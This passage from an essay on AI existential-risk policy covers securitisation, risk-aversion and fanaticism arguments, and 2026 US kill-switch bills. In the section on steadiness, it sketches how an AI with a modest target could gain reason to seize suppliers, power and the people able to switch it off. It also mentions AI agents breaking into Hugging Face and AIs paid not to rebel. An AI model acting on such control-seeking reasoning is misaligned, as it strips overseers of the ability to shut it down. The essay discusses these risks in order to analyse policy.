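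He also thinks Aschenbrenner's own assumptions imply that war is more likely. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power that saw its rival getting close to building it would have a strong reason to strike first. A project on that scale would be hard to keep secret.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of this reasoning, but their strategy is hard to reconcile with Futerman's broader claim because they make the nation the referent object and still recommend restraint. Restraint may depend instead on whether officials think the race can be won at all.

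Their strategy also has problems. The two sides would have to agree roughly on which projects were destabilising, and each would need to know how far the other had progressed. A mistaken report that a rival was close to superintelligence could trigger the attack that the threat was meant to prevent. Rendall's argument about nuclear deterrence also applies, because a standing threat of sabotage might work in almost every year and still end in disaster.

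### Would different words change anything?

A sceptic can answer that states will race for AI whatever they say they are protecting, because it promises wealth and military power. Whether this is right depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing while its rival does not. The table below shows how one of two rival governments scores each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The other government scores them the same way from its own side.

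| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 if it expects to control what it builds, 2 if it fears it will not | 1 |

A government that expects to control its AI does better by racing whatever its rival does, so speeches about humanity are useless. But if it comes to fear losing control, and lowers the value it places on the prize from 4 to 2, it does better by holding back as long as it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. What leaders say can then matter a great deal, because a president who describes the rival as a mortal enemy gives both governments a reason to expect a race.

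The sceptic is right about governments that aren't worried about the risk, but Sears is closer to right about those that are. Sears includes the balance of power among his three conditions, so he doesn't claim that language alone is enough. Solid evidence that AI systems escape control might do more than any change of language to reduce what governments expect to gain from advanced AI.

Futerman argues that the position is better than in 1946 in one respect. The United States already had the bomb then, and the Soviet Union would not give up building its own while the Americans kept theirs. Nobody has superintelligence yet, and no state can be sure of winning a race for it, so both sides might prefer that neither gets it. This is a real advantage, although software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. He also notes that officials drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year,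 but the plan's failure makes this less encouraging. He concedes that there may be too little time if superintelligence is only a few years away.

A different objection is that governments can protect everyone while trying only to protect their own people. If Britain makes AI companies refuse to help anyone design a dangerous virus, it does so to protect people in Britain, but preventing an epidemic there also protects the countries it would have spread to. Nixon gave up biological weapons largely because doing so served American interests, and his decision still helped bring about an international ban.

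Measures of this kind work because every government wants to stop terrorists and prevent accidents. National interests diverge from humanity's when a country believes its safety depends on having a more powerful system than its rival. Futerman himself supports better protection against the theft of advanced models, and thinks governments can arrange it through ordinary politics.

Lewis-Jones (2025) goes further in this direction in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. He applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and is at least as critical of national security thinking as Futerman, but he believes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. In a sense, existential security is already in their interest, because a nuclear war would destroy the states that fought it. Someone who wanted an agreement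 on AI could likewise appeal to national survival to argue for restraint, by telling American officials that a superintelligence outside anyone's control would be as dangerous to the United States as to China.

### Who speaks for humanity

Futerman thinks that presenting AI as a threat to humanity, if governments accepted it, would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are much less confident. Tom Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry developed the idea of riskification. They credit Sears as the first in the field to think systematically about what security means. But they regard his framework as itself a securitising move, and they ask who will use it.

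Anyone who speaks for humanity belongs to a particular country and class. Hobson and Corry point out that people have often defined humanity to suit themselves and excluded those they called savages. They add that treating everyone alive as a single endangered population hides large differences in how much people contribute to the danger and how exposed they are to it.

Hobson and Corry are also uneasy about combining the language of security with the language of risk. Conditions that might one day lead to harm are everywhere, and if each can justify emergency measures, it's hard to say what governments would have to leave alone. They cite Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic sign of where this could lead.

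Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. In their last objection, Hobson and Corry reply that the Copenhagen School took this logic, including its enemies and emergency powers, from the practice of national governments. Applying it to the whole planet could implicitly bring in the idea of a world state. They think it more likely that the strongest existing states would take charge of protecting humanity, and that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

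The war on terror is a fair example of what they fear. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government presented terrorism as a danger to the whole civilised world. China had mostly described unrest in its Xinjiang region as separatism, but it now called the unrest terrorism and joined the common cause. Years later, it held very large numbers of people there in internment camps.

Sears anticipated some of this. In reflections from 2020 that Belfield quotes, Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had glossed over differences between people. He wanted a global discussion about which dangers to prioritise.

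His defenders can add that nations have no neutral spokesmen either. A president who claims to speak for America speaks for some Americans more than others, but few people conclude from this that countries should have no defence. Most people want to avoid extinction, whatever else they disagree about. And if nobody acts for humanity, the firms and states with the most computing power will decide what happens.

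These are good replies to the claim that nobody can legitimately speak for humanity, but they are weaker against the worry about who will enforce the rules. Sears's own examples of success are mixed evidence on enforcement. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They gave poorer countries extra time and later extra money, and they did not need a global police force. But this looks more like ordinary diplomacy, or riskification, than like the extraordinary action in Sears's theory. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is closer to what Hobson and Corry have in mind. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build a bomb. The five promised in return to negotiate disarmament, but they still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

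Futerman and his fellow critics of the AI race therefore want something that Hobson and Corry distrust. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban anyone from training an AI system above a certain size, and to jointly shut down any data centre, anywhere, that broke the rule. Futerman would consider this close to success, because two rivals would have put a common danger ahead of their contest. Hobson and Corry would ask why people in India or Brazil should trust a rule that the two leading AI powers wrote and would enforce, and that would keep those powers in the lead.

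Baruch and Gromyko faced the same difficulty over the veto in 1946. Removing it would have let the Security Council punish any country that cheated, but the Soviet Union expected America's friends to outvote it and saw little difference between humanity's judgement and that of the United States. If the veto had stayed, any great power could have blocked its own punishment, so none would have been bound to obey.

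## Variance-intolerant reasoning: from irreversible loss to strict control

The power to shut down any data centre in the world would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and the people who would grant it usually know that. They argue for it because extinction is irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law and voters can remove a bad government. It therefore seems sensible to accept large losses elsewhere to make extinction less likely.

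This reasoning is variance-intolerant if it leads people to choose the policy with the narrowest spread of outcomes, or the smallest chance of the worst one, over a policy that does better on average. These two criteria sometimes lead to opposite policies, even though they can sound like the same kind of caution.

### Why permanent loss seems to call for caution

If you could repeat a gamble with a 90% chance of increasing your savings by half and a 10% chance of losing them all, each round would multiply your savings by 1.35 on average. Playing every round would therefore maximise your expected savings. After 20 rounds, the average result would be about 400 times what you started with, but you would have an 88% chance of having nothing. The average is high only because about one gambler in eight would end up with more than 3,000 times their original savings.

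If a large group of gamblers agreed to share their winnings, the average outcome would be a good guide for each of them. Humanity has only one history and can't share in the luck of others. Aircraft engineers learn from crashes, but humanity can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

This explains why people distrust averages when a loss is permanent, but it doesn't justify more caution than the average supports. The average can already include a very low value for extinction, to reflect the future that would be lost. Adding a further penalty for permanence would count the same loss twice, unless there is a separate reason to dislike risk itself.

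### Four rules and two policies

People can choose between risky policies by at least four rules. They can maximise expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They can penalise variance, subtracting more from a policy's expected value the more widely its outcomes are spread. They can minimise the chance of extinction and ignore everything else. Or they can follow maxipok and minimise the chance of any existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

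The invented example below compares two policies on AI. Under lasting tyranny people go on living, but with very little of what makes life good.

| | Extinction (value 0) | Lasting tyranny (value 5) | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | 10% | 1% | 89%, worth 100 |
| Strict control | 4% | 3% | 93%, worth 95 |

Strict control makes extinction much less likely and tyranny somewhat more likely. It also makes the good future slightly worse, perhaps because people do without some useful machines or live with more surveillance.

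Ordinary regulation has a slightly higher expected value than strict control (89.05 compared with 88.50), but its outcomes are more spread out. Variance, the average squared distance from the expected value, is about 970 for regulation and 562 for control. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 31.2 for regulation and 23.7 for control. Someone who subtracts more than about 0.0013 points for each unit of variance will prefer control. The table below uses a penalty of 0.01 points per unit.

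| Rule | Ordinary regulation | Strict control | Choice | Control loses if its tyranny risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 89.05 | 88.50 | Regulation | 2.4% |
| Penalise variance | 79.35 | 82.88 | Control | 5.2% |
| Minimise the chance of extinction | 10% | 4% | Control | No limit |
| Maxipok (chance of any existential catastrophe) | 11% | 7% | Control | 7% |

The last column shows what happens if control carries a different risk of tyranny while its extinction risk stays at 4%. At a tyranny risk of 2%, all four rules favour control. At 6%, only maxipok and the extinction rule still do. Someone who cares only about extinction would choose control even if it were 96% likely to end in permanent tyranny. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the policy. A small error in estimating the risk of tyranny can also change the answer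 under every rule except the extinction rule.

### Disliking the worst outcome and disliking spread

A policy that was certain to kill everybody would have no variance. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of variance, ordinary regulation scores about minus 8 and certain extinction scores 0, so the rule ranks extinction higher. The rule can also lower a policy's score when its outcomes improve. Suppose that half of the good futures under ordinary regulation were worth 150 instead of 100. No outcome would be worse, but the variance would increase and the score would drop to about minus 96.

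Most advocates of strict control object to the worst outcomes rather than to unpredictability itself, and would welcome more variety among the best ones. A measure that narrows the range of possible futures, such as putting one authority in charge of all advanced AI, is therefore not safer for that reason alone. Its supporters have to show that it removes bad futures rather than good ones.

To get from a fear of the worst outcome to control without limit, they need four premises:

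1. The stake outweighs everything else.
2. Control lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe, including tyranny.
3. People can later reverse whatever control costs them.
4. Nothing milder would work.

In the worked example, the second premise holds as long as the risk of control leading to tyranny stays below 7%. The third premise is false because the good future is permanently worth 95 instead of 100.

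### How large the stake is

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a series of simple models to argue that, counterintuitively, a higher risk of extinction often makes preventing it less valuable.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, then this century and all that follow are worth v/r on average. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and does nothing about later risks, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore:

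f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The value of reducing the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it is 20% or 2%. A measure against the larger risk is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity then probably won't last much longer.

Even if the future will be better than the present, reducing existential risk is worth far less on the pessimist's high estimate of that risk than on a low one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but less than five times that value when the risk is 20%.

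The pessimist's best answer is that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on protection, while the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time left. The table gives his figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is now 20% per century.

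| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the stake is enormous only if the danger is short and the world afterwards is very safe. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they spend more on clean air. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly blame new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their spending optimally. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken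 over the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside one argument as too large for his paper. Advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. If this is why the future is so valuable, the case for control is partly circular, because the future has that enormous value only if somebody gains lasting control and uses it well.

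The models also make it harder to defend a promise that control will be temporary. If the risk stays at 20% per century, removing all of it for one century is worth only one extra century of human life, while cutting it by 90% in every future century is worth 45 extra centuries. Unless the danger will soon pass by itself, nearly all the benefit comes from permanent control, which conflicts with the third premise.

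Extinction is still important. A 10% chance that everybody now alive will die means about 800 million expected deaths, which would justify very large efforts even if the future counted for nothing. But a stake of that size can be weighed against others, such as wars, poverty and the loss of liberty, contrary to the first premise.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous loss

In the present debate about AI, Carlsmith and Hubinger have both given estimates of the risk above 10%, so it is inaccurate to call worry about extinction fanatical on the grounds that the probability is minute, as some people do. The charge of fanaticism has more force against particular measures. Suppose that the future could contain 10 million billion lives, and that reading one more engineer's private messages lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. That saves 10,000 lives on average, so it looks worth doing,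 and so does reading the next engineer's messages. By this reasoning, a government should never stop if the stake is large enough.

Fanaticism in the technical sense covers losses as well as gains. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) describes it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a still worse disaster is worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better.

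Imagine that you are certain to receive something good. Someone offers to make it ten times better if you accept a 1% lower chance of getting it. The offer seems reasonable, so you accept, and they keep offering to multiply the prize by ten for another 1% cut in your remaining chance. After a thousand such trades, your chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000. Most people find it absurd to accept the whole series, but the alternatives are also unappealing. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risk has to accept one of three unpleasant conclusions: the whole series is worth accepting (recklessness), people may turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk (timidity), or A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

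Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives further reasons not to reject fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must turn down some attractive trade-offs, and may have to let a decision today depend on remote events that it cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. According to *Summary*, a digest of Christian Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney suggests a possible middle position, in which a reasonable person's preferences can be incomplete, so taking the long shot is rationally permissible but not required.

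Even if fanaticism were correct, advocates of unlimited control would struggle to justify their position. Each new power also has a tiny chance of making a tyranny permanent, and the same enormous stake multiplies that chance. Advocates would have to know which of two probabilities of about one in a trillion was larger, and nobody can estimate such probabilities. When measures change the risk by whole percentage points, people can argue from evidence, and the puzzle about fanaticism hardly matters.

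### Losses that fall short of catastrophe

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author object that maxipok ignores losses in the value of a good future. They imagine that small terrorist groups will be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, forming the government lowers its expected value from 99 to 95. Maxipok still favours this strict control, partly because it ignores the fall in the value of the good future from 100 to 95.

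They divide the effect of a policy into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. For the change from regulation to control:

Change in expected value = (P_control − P_regulation) × K_regulation + P_control × (K_control − K_regulation)

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which in the worked example is 0.04 × 100, or 4 points. The second is the change in how good a surviving civilisation will be, which is 0.93 × (−5), or −4.65. Together they come to −0.65. Tyranny is worth 5 points and is two percentage points more likely under control, which adds 0.10. The total is −0.55, the difference between the two expected values. Someone who follows maxipok counts only the gain of 4 points.

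Ignoring the second part would be harmless if every future were either almost worthless or almost perfect. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter statement of the same case, calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, all that matters is making an almost perfect future more likely. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many likely futures lie in between.

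A defender of maxipok might say that any decent civilisation will gradually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and his co-author reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so nearly any flourishing society comes close to it. They answer that suffering seems to have no matching limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. Their most convincing point is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future, and some may use their share well while others waste it, so the whole would be neither excellent nor worthless.

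A better defence of control is that the loss of 5% might be temporary, because people could end the controls once the danger had passed. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt this. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and very advanced AI might arrive during those twenty. AI systems could then enforce the dictator's rules indefinitely, because they can check their goals against stored originals. MacAskill and his co-author think a permanent settlement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. That is a judgement, but the mechanism is plausible, so an expiry date in a law offers little protection if the government has become impossible to remove by then.

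They don't oppose restrictions as such. They list limits on computing power among the ways to gain time before irreversible decisions, alongside treaties that lapse unless countries renew them and institutions that keep any one country or company from dominating AI. These proposals count against the fourth premise because some of them lower the risk of tyranny and still allow efforts to lower the risk of extinction, though nobody has shown that the proposals would be enough.

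### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that more caution can be a reason to hasten extinction, whereas the discussion so far has suggested that it means more effort to prevent extinction.

He starts with a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second is better on average, but it seems perfectly reasonable to choose the first. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes. The weight of an outcome is:

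R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

If R leaves every probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use R(p) = p^1.5, which makes the even chance of 100 birds equivalent to about 35 birds for certain.

Pettigrew then applies the theory to humanity. In his example, the chance of extinction within a century is one in 100. There is a one in 100,000 chance of a billion years in which nearly everybody is extremely happy, and a one in 10 million chance of a billion years in which nearly everybody suffers, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. The remaining probability goes to middling futures, which matter little by comparison. He assumes that the miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and that preventing extinction raises the probability of both by the same proportion.

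On the ordinary calculation, the happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the miserable one, so preventing extinction is extremely valuable. With the cautious function, the happy future's weight falls to about one in 32 million and the miserable future's rises to about one in 7 million, so the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much. The cautious person should therefore donate to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

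Pettigrew argues that this may apply to everyone, not only to unusually nervous people, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who dislike risk. In his example, a climber leading seven others on a rope must decide, without being able to ask them, whether to try a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would take the risk and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back. He doesn't conclude that anybody should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the argument's result as proof that one of its assumptions is wrong, and he leaves open which one.

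The argument does show that caution favours no particular policy until someone specifies the worst outcome. If lasting tyranny in the worked example were worth −100 instead of 5, extinction would no longer be the worst outcome. Anyone who wanted to minimise the chance of the worst outcome would then switch from control to regulation, because the risk of tyranny is 3% under control and 1% under regulation.

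Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a good answer to Pettigrew's practical conclusion. If we most fear a long miserable future, we can work against its causes directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. However much people dislike risk, it is better to turn a given chance of misery into a chance of a decent future than into a chance of extinction. They add that nobody could bring about a peaceful, voluntary extinction, and that the realistic methods, such as war or reckless AI development, would also make misery more likely. The same answer applies to strict control, since a government that fears extinction should first look for measures that reduce that risk without making tyranny more likely.

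They also suggest a different reason for the climber to turn back, her duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. The same duty applies to a company that builds a dangerous AI system and to a government that takes powers it may never give up, since both impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

They also object that our choices affect how future people will feel about risk. They imagine a couple choosing where to live, whose child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb but bold in a busy city. It is unclear whose attitude to risk should guide the choice. Likewise, several generations of strict control might produce timid citizens who approve of it, while a freer society might produce people who are glad the risk was taken. Neither group's approval would show that the original decision was right.

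### How steadiness can add to the danger

Pursuing stability can create new risks, even where stability is a sensible aim. A machine told to make as many goods as possible has an obvious reason to seize resources. A short argument in AI safety research suggests that a machine told to make exactly 15 a day may not be much safer.

Let v be the number of goods the machine makes, and suppose that its score is −(v − 15)², so that it loses points for missing the target in either direction. Its expected score is then:

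−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

The machine can remove the second term by making the right number on average, but the first remains as long as anything unpredictable affects production. If late deliveries mean that it makes 12 on half the days and 18 on the others, its average is on target but its expected score is −9. Taking over its suppliers might reduce the variation to one unit either way and raise the score to −1. To gain the last point, it might have to control the power supply and the people who could switch the machine off. Even a modest target therefore gives the machine a reason to control its surroundings. This is only a sketch of a proof, and it doesn't show that the machine will be able to take control or that nothing else will deter it.

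Risk aversion may also restrain a machine. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that in many circumstances people could pay them not to rebel. An attempt to take over the world might fail, so a cautious system could prefer a modest but certain reward. The two arguments are compatible, because a system that dislikes gambling with its reward has a reason to avoid rebellion while the outcome is uncertain, but if it became nearly sure of winning, control would be the steadier option.

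The first argument applies to institutions only by analogy. An agency ordered to keep AI accidents at zero would have some reason to watch laboratories, then chip factories, then researchers' private computers, because each might be the source of the next accident. But an agency's staff want different things, courts can overrule it and a legislature sets its budget, so it differs from a single machine with a formula for a goal. Many central banks have inflation targets, and they have not taken control of the shops that set prices. The analogy is a reason to limit an agency's means as well as its aims, and to avoid a target of zero.

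Safety measures may also delay a failure and make it larger. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind onlooker should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher, and she will then die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They think that much AI safety work may resemble the chalk. Their argument has four premises: a serious failure will occur at some point; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be; safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails; and we should not do what we expect to make things worse.

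The argument does not apply to all precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more powerful. The authors accept ordinary measures that limit damage, provided these don't speed up the development of stronger AI. They present their conclusion as a puzzle and want people who favour safety work to identify which premise they reject.

An optimist will reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety, unlike destruction, requires precision, just as a dartboard's bullseye is harder to hit than the wall. This is a reason to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but disaster isn't certain if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

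The second premise is also questionable, because it judges a policy by the first failure instead of by everything that follows. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If we save the village, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but plainly we should still save the village. The authors concede this, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure that later disasters will happen regardless, and that a small early disaster might help prevent a large one. That is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than their original one.

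The argument is most useful for distinguishing between kinds of control. It counts heavily against a secret national project that hides small failures and keeps building stronger systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face revealed a fault while people could still shut them down. If better barriers had contained the agents but left the fault uncorrected, the fault might have appeared later in a more capable system.

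The argument has less force against a limit on how powerful AI may become. Such a limit is like stopping the climber at four feet rather than giving her chalk. The authors mention bans on some kinds of research as a possible consequence of their reasoning. But a ban avoids the problem only while it holds. If computer chips kept getting cheaper and faster during the ban, the first developer to break it could build a far more powerful system than the one the ban was meant to prevent.

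## Does the existential-risk framing justify extraordinary control?

Somebody has to enforce a ban on more powerful AI, and many critics of the existential-risk framing fear the enforcers more than the machines. Their argument has three premises:

1. Once people accept that a danger threatens everyone's survival, survival outranks liberty, privacy and democratic procedure.
2. Officials then gain powers that legislatures and courts would otherwise refuse them.
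3. Those powers outlast the danger, and officials abuse them.

The critics conclude that the framing is harmful even if AI is dangerous. Their argument is about how people and governments behave when frightened, so it can be settled by evidence about laws and past emergencies, but not by evidence about AI systems.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The critics' favourite example comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few of the world's billions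 of people would have used it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what the law forbids, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He thinks extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance would protect against many kinds of black ball. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers when someone seems to be building a weapon.

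Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought nobody could be confident that it was false. He warned that surveillance on this scale could help a despot take or keep power, and that building such a system creates that risk even if its builders never mean to switch it on. He also did not conclude that, if the hypothesis is true, the world should adopt either remedy, all things considered.

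Bostrom doesn't hold that survival outranks everything else, but one detail of his paper supports the critics. He defines the devastation of civilisation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so neither is an existential catastrophe by his earlier definition. His argument for extreme measures seemed to depend on permanent loss, but it also covers terrible, temporary losses, and somebody less careful could lower the threshold further.

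The panopticon is also a remedy for technology that anybody can use at home, whereas the most advanced AI systems, for now, depend on large data centres full of specialised chips. A government can find those data centres without putting a camera on every citizen.

### The fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a religious version of the critics' argument in four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He said the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, would rise to power by promising peace and safety to people terrified of technology. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure.

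The argument doesn't depend on the theology. Only an authority over the whole world could stop dangerous research everywhere, and people who feared catastrophe enough might agree to create one. Such an authority would have no foreign rivals, and dissidents would have nowhere to flee, so it might never fall. Thiel doesn't deny that technology could be catastrophic. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, he asked people who worry about existential risks to count a totalitarian world state among them. Bostrom has done so since 2002. Their disagreement is mostly about which catastrophe is likelier. (Douthat suggested that an Antichrist would find Palantir's products useful, which is awkward for Thiel but doesn't answer his argument.)

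The weak step in the argument is the claim that fear would lead to a world state. Presidents and protesters have warned of nuclear annihilation for eighty years, yet governments have not come close to merging. Even the Baruch Plan, which covered only atomic energy, failed. Thiel could answer that AI would make a world state much easier to run. That is a reason to fear such a state once it exists, but it doesn't make rival governments more willing to create one.

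*Existential Risk?*, which the writer John Robb published soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, makes a secular version of the argument. Robb thinks that people connected by networks can hardly agree on anything positive but can still unite against a threat, so anyone who wants power has a reason to make threats sound bigger. He lists terrorism after 2001, the 2008 financial collapse and the 2020 pandemic as cases in which talk of existential danger justified measures that did more long-term harm than the threat itself.

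His three examples support the third premise to very different degrees. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the National Security Agency later used one of its provisions to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress had given that provision an expiry date but kept renewing it, and the public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013. This is almost exactly what the critics predict. The financial crisis fits badly, because Robb's complaint is that prosecutors let bankers off, which is a failure to use ordinary powers, and because the American government later sold the bank stakes it had bought. After the pandemic, nearly the opposite happened in much of the United States. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) says that legal and popular support for sweeping action by state governors eroded in many states, and that many legislatures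 gained authority over emergencies.

Robb doubted that the 2023 letter would lead to a pause, and he was right. He also predicted that those who control AI systems would use the danger to justify absolute control. He wanted to make companies open-source any AI they had trained on people's data without consent, so that more people could spot its faults. That would prevent a monopoly, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Robb could accept that because he thought AI systems only simulated intelligence and were handy tools, not threats. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 make this much harder to believe.

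### What legislators have proposed

In 2026 the second premise became easier to test, because American legislators proposed specific powers over advanced AI. On 23 July Ted Lieu, who had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the most discussed bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

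Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the companies control it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give most authority to the Department of Commerce and independent auditors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published the most far-reaching proposal, a draft international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence.

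| Proposal | Who decides | What sets it off | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's bill | The company | A system that has become uncontrollable | The company shuts it down |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | An imminent risk of catastrophe | Orders to suspend or restrict a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already happened | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
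| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, then a new regulator | No incident needed | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | No incident needed | Limits on training, chips and research |

To judge whether such a power is extraordinary, it helps to ask whether governments already hold a similar one over other products. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. The order took effect at once, had no end date and lasted 20 months. American drug law lets the health secretary suspend a medicine immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, and the manufacturer then gets a prompt hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 to suspend the diabetes drug phenformin. Few people would call either decision a departure from normal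 politics.

By this standard, Kennedy's bill is an ordinary product requirement, like a rule that factory machines must have a stop button. Most of the FRONTIER Act is ordinary too. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management plans, audits and reports of serious incidents. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill's emergency power covers development as well as deployment, so the secretary could stop a company from finishing a model that nobody outside the company had used. But the threshold is high. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, another tracker's summary, puts it at harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The emergency power is close to the power over medicines, although an official can judge a drug from its effects on patients and would have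 to judge an unfinished AI system from tests.

The Kill Switch Act resembles the grounding of an aircraft in most respects. It applies to systems whose computing cost more than $100 million and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and choose a response in proportion to the incident. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.

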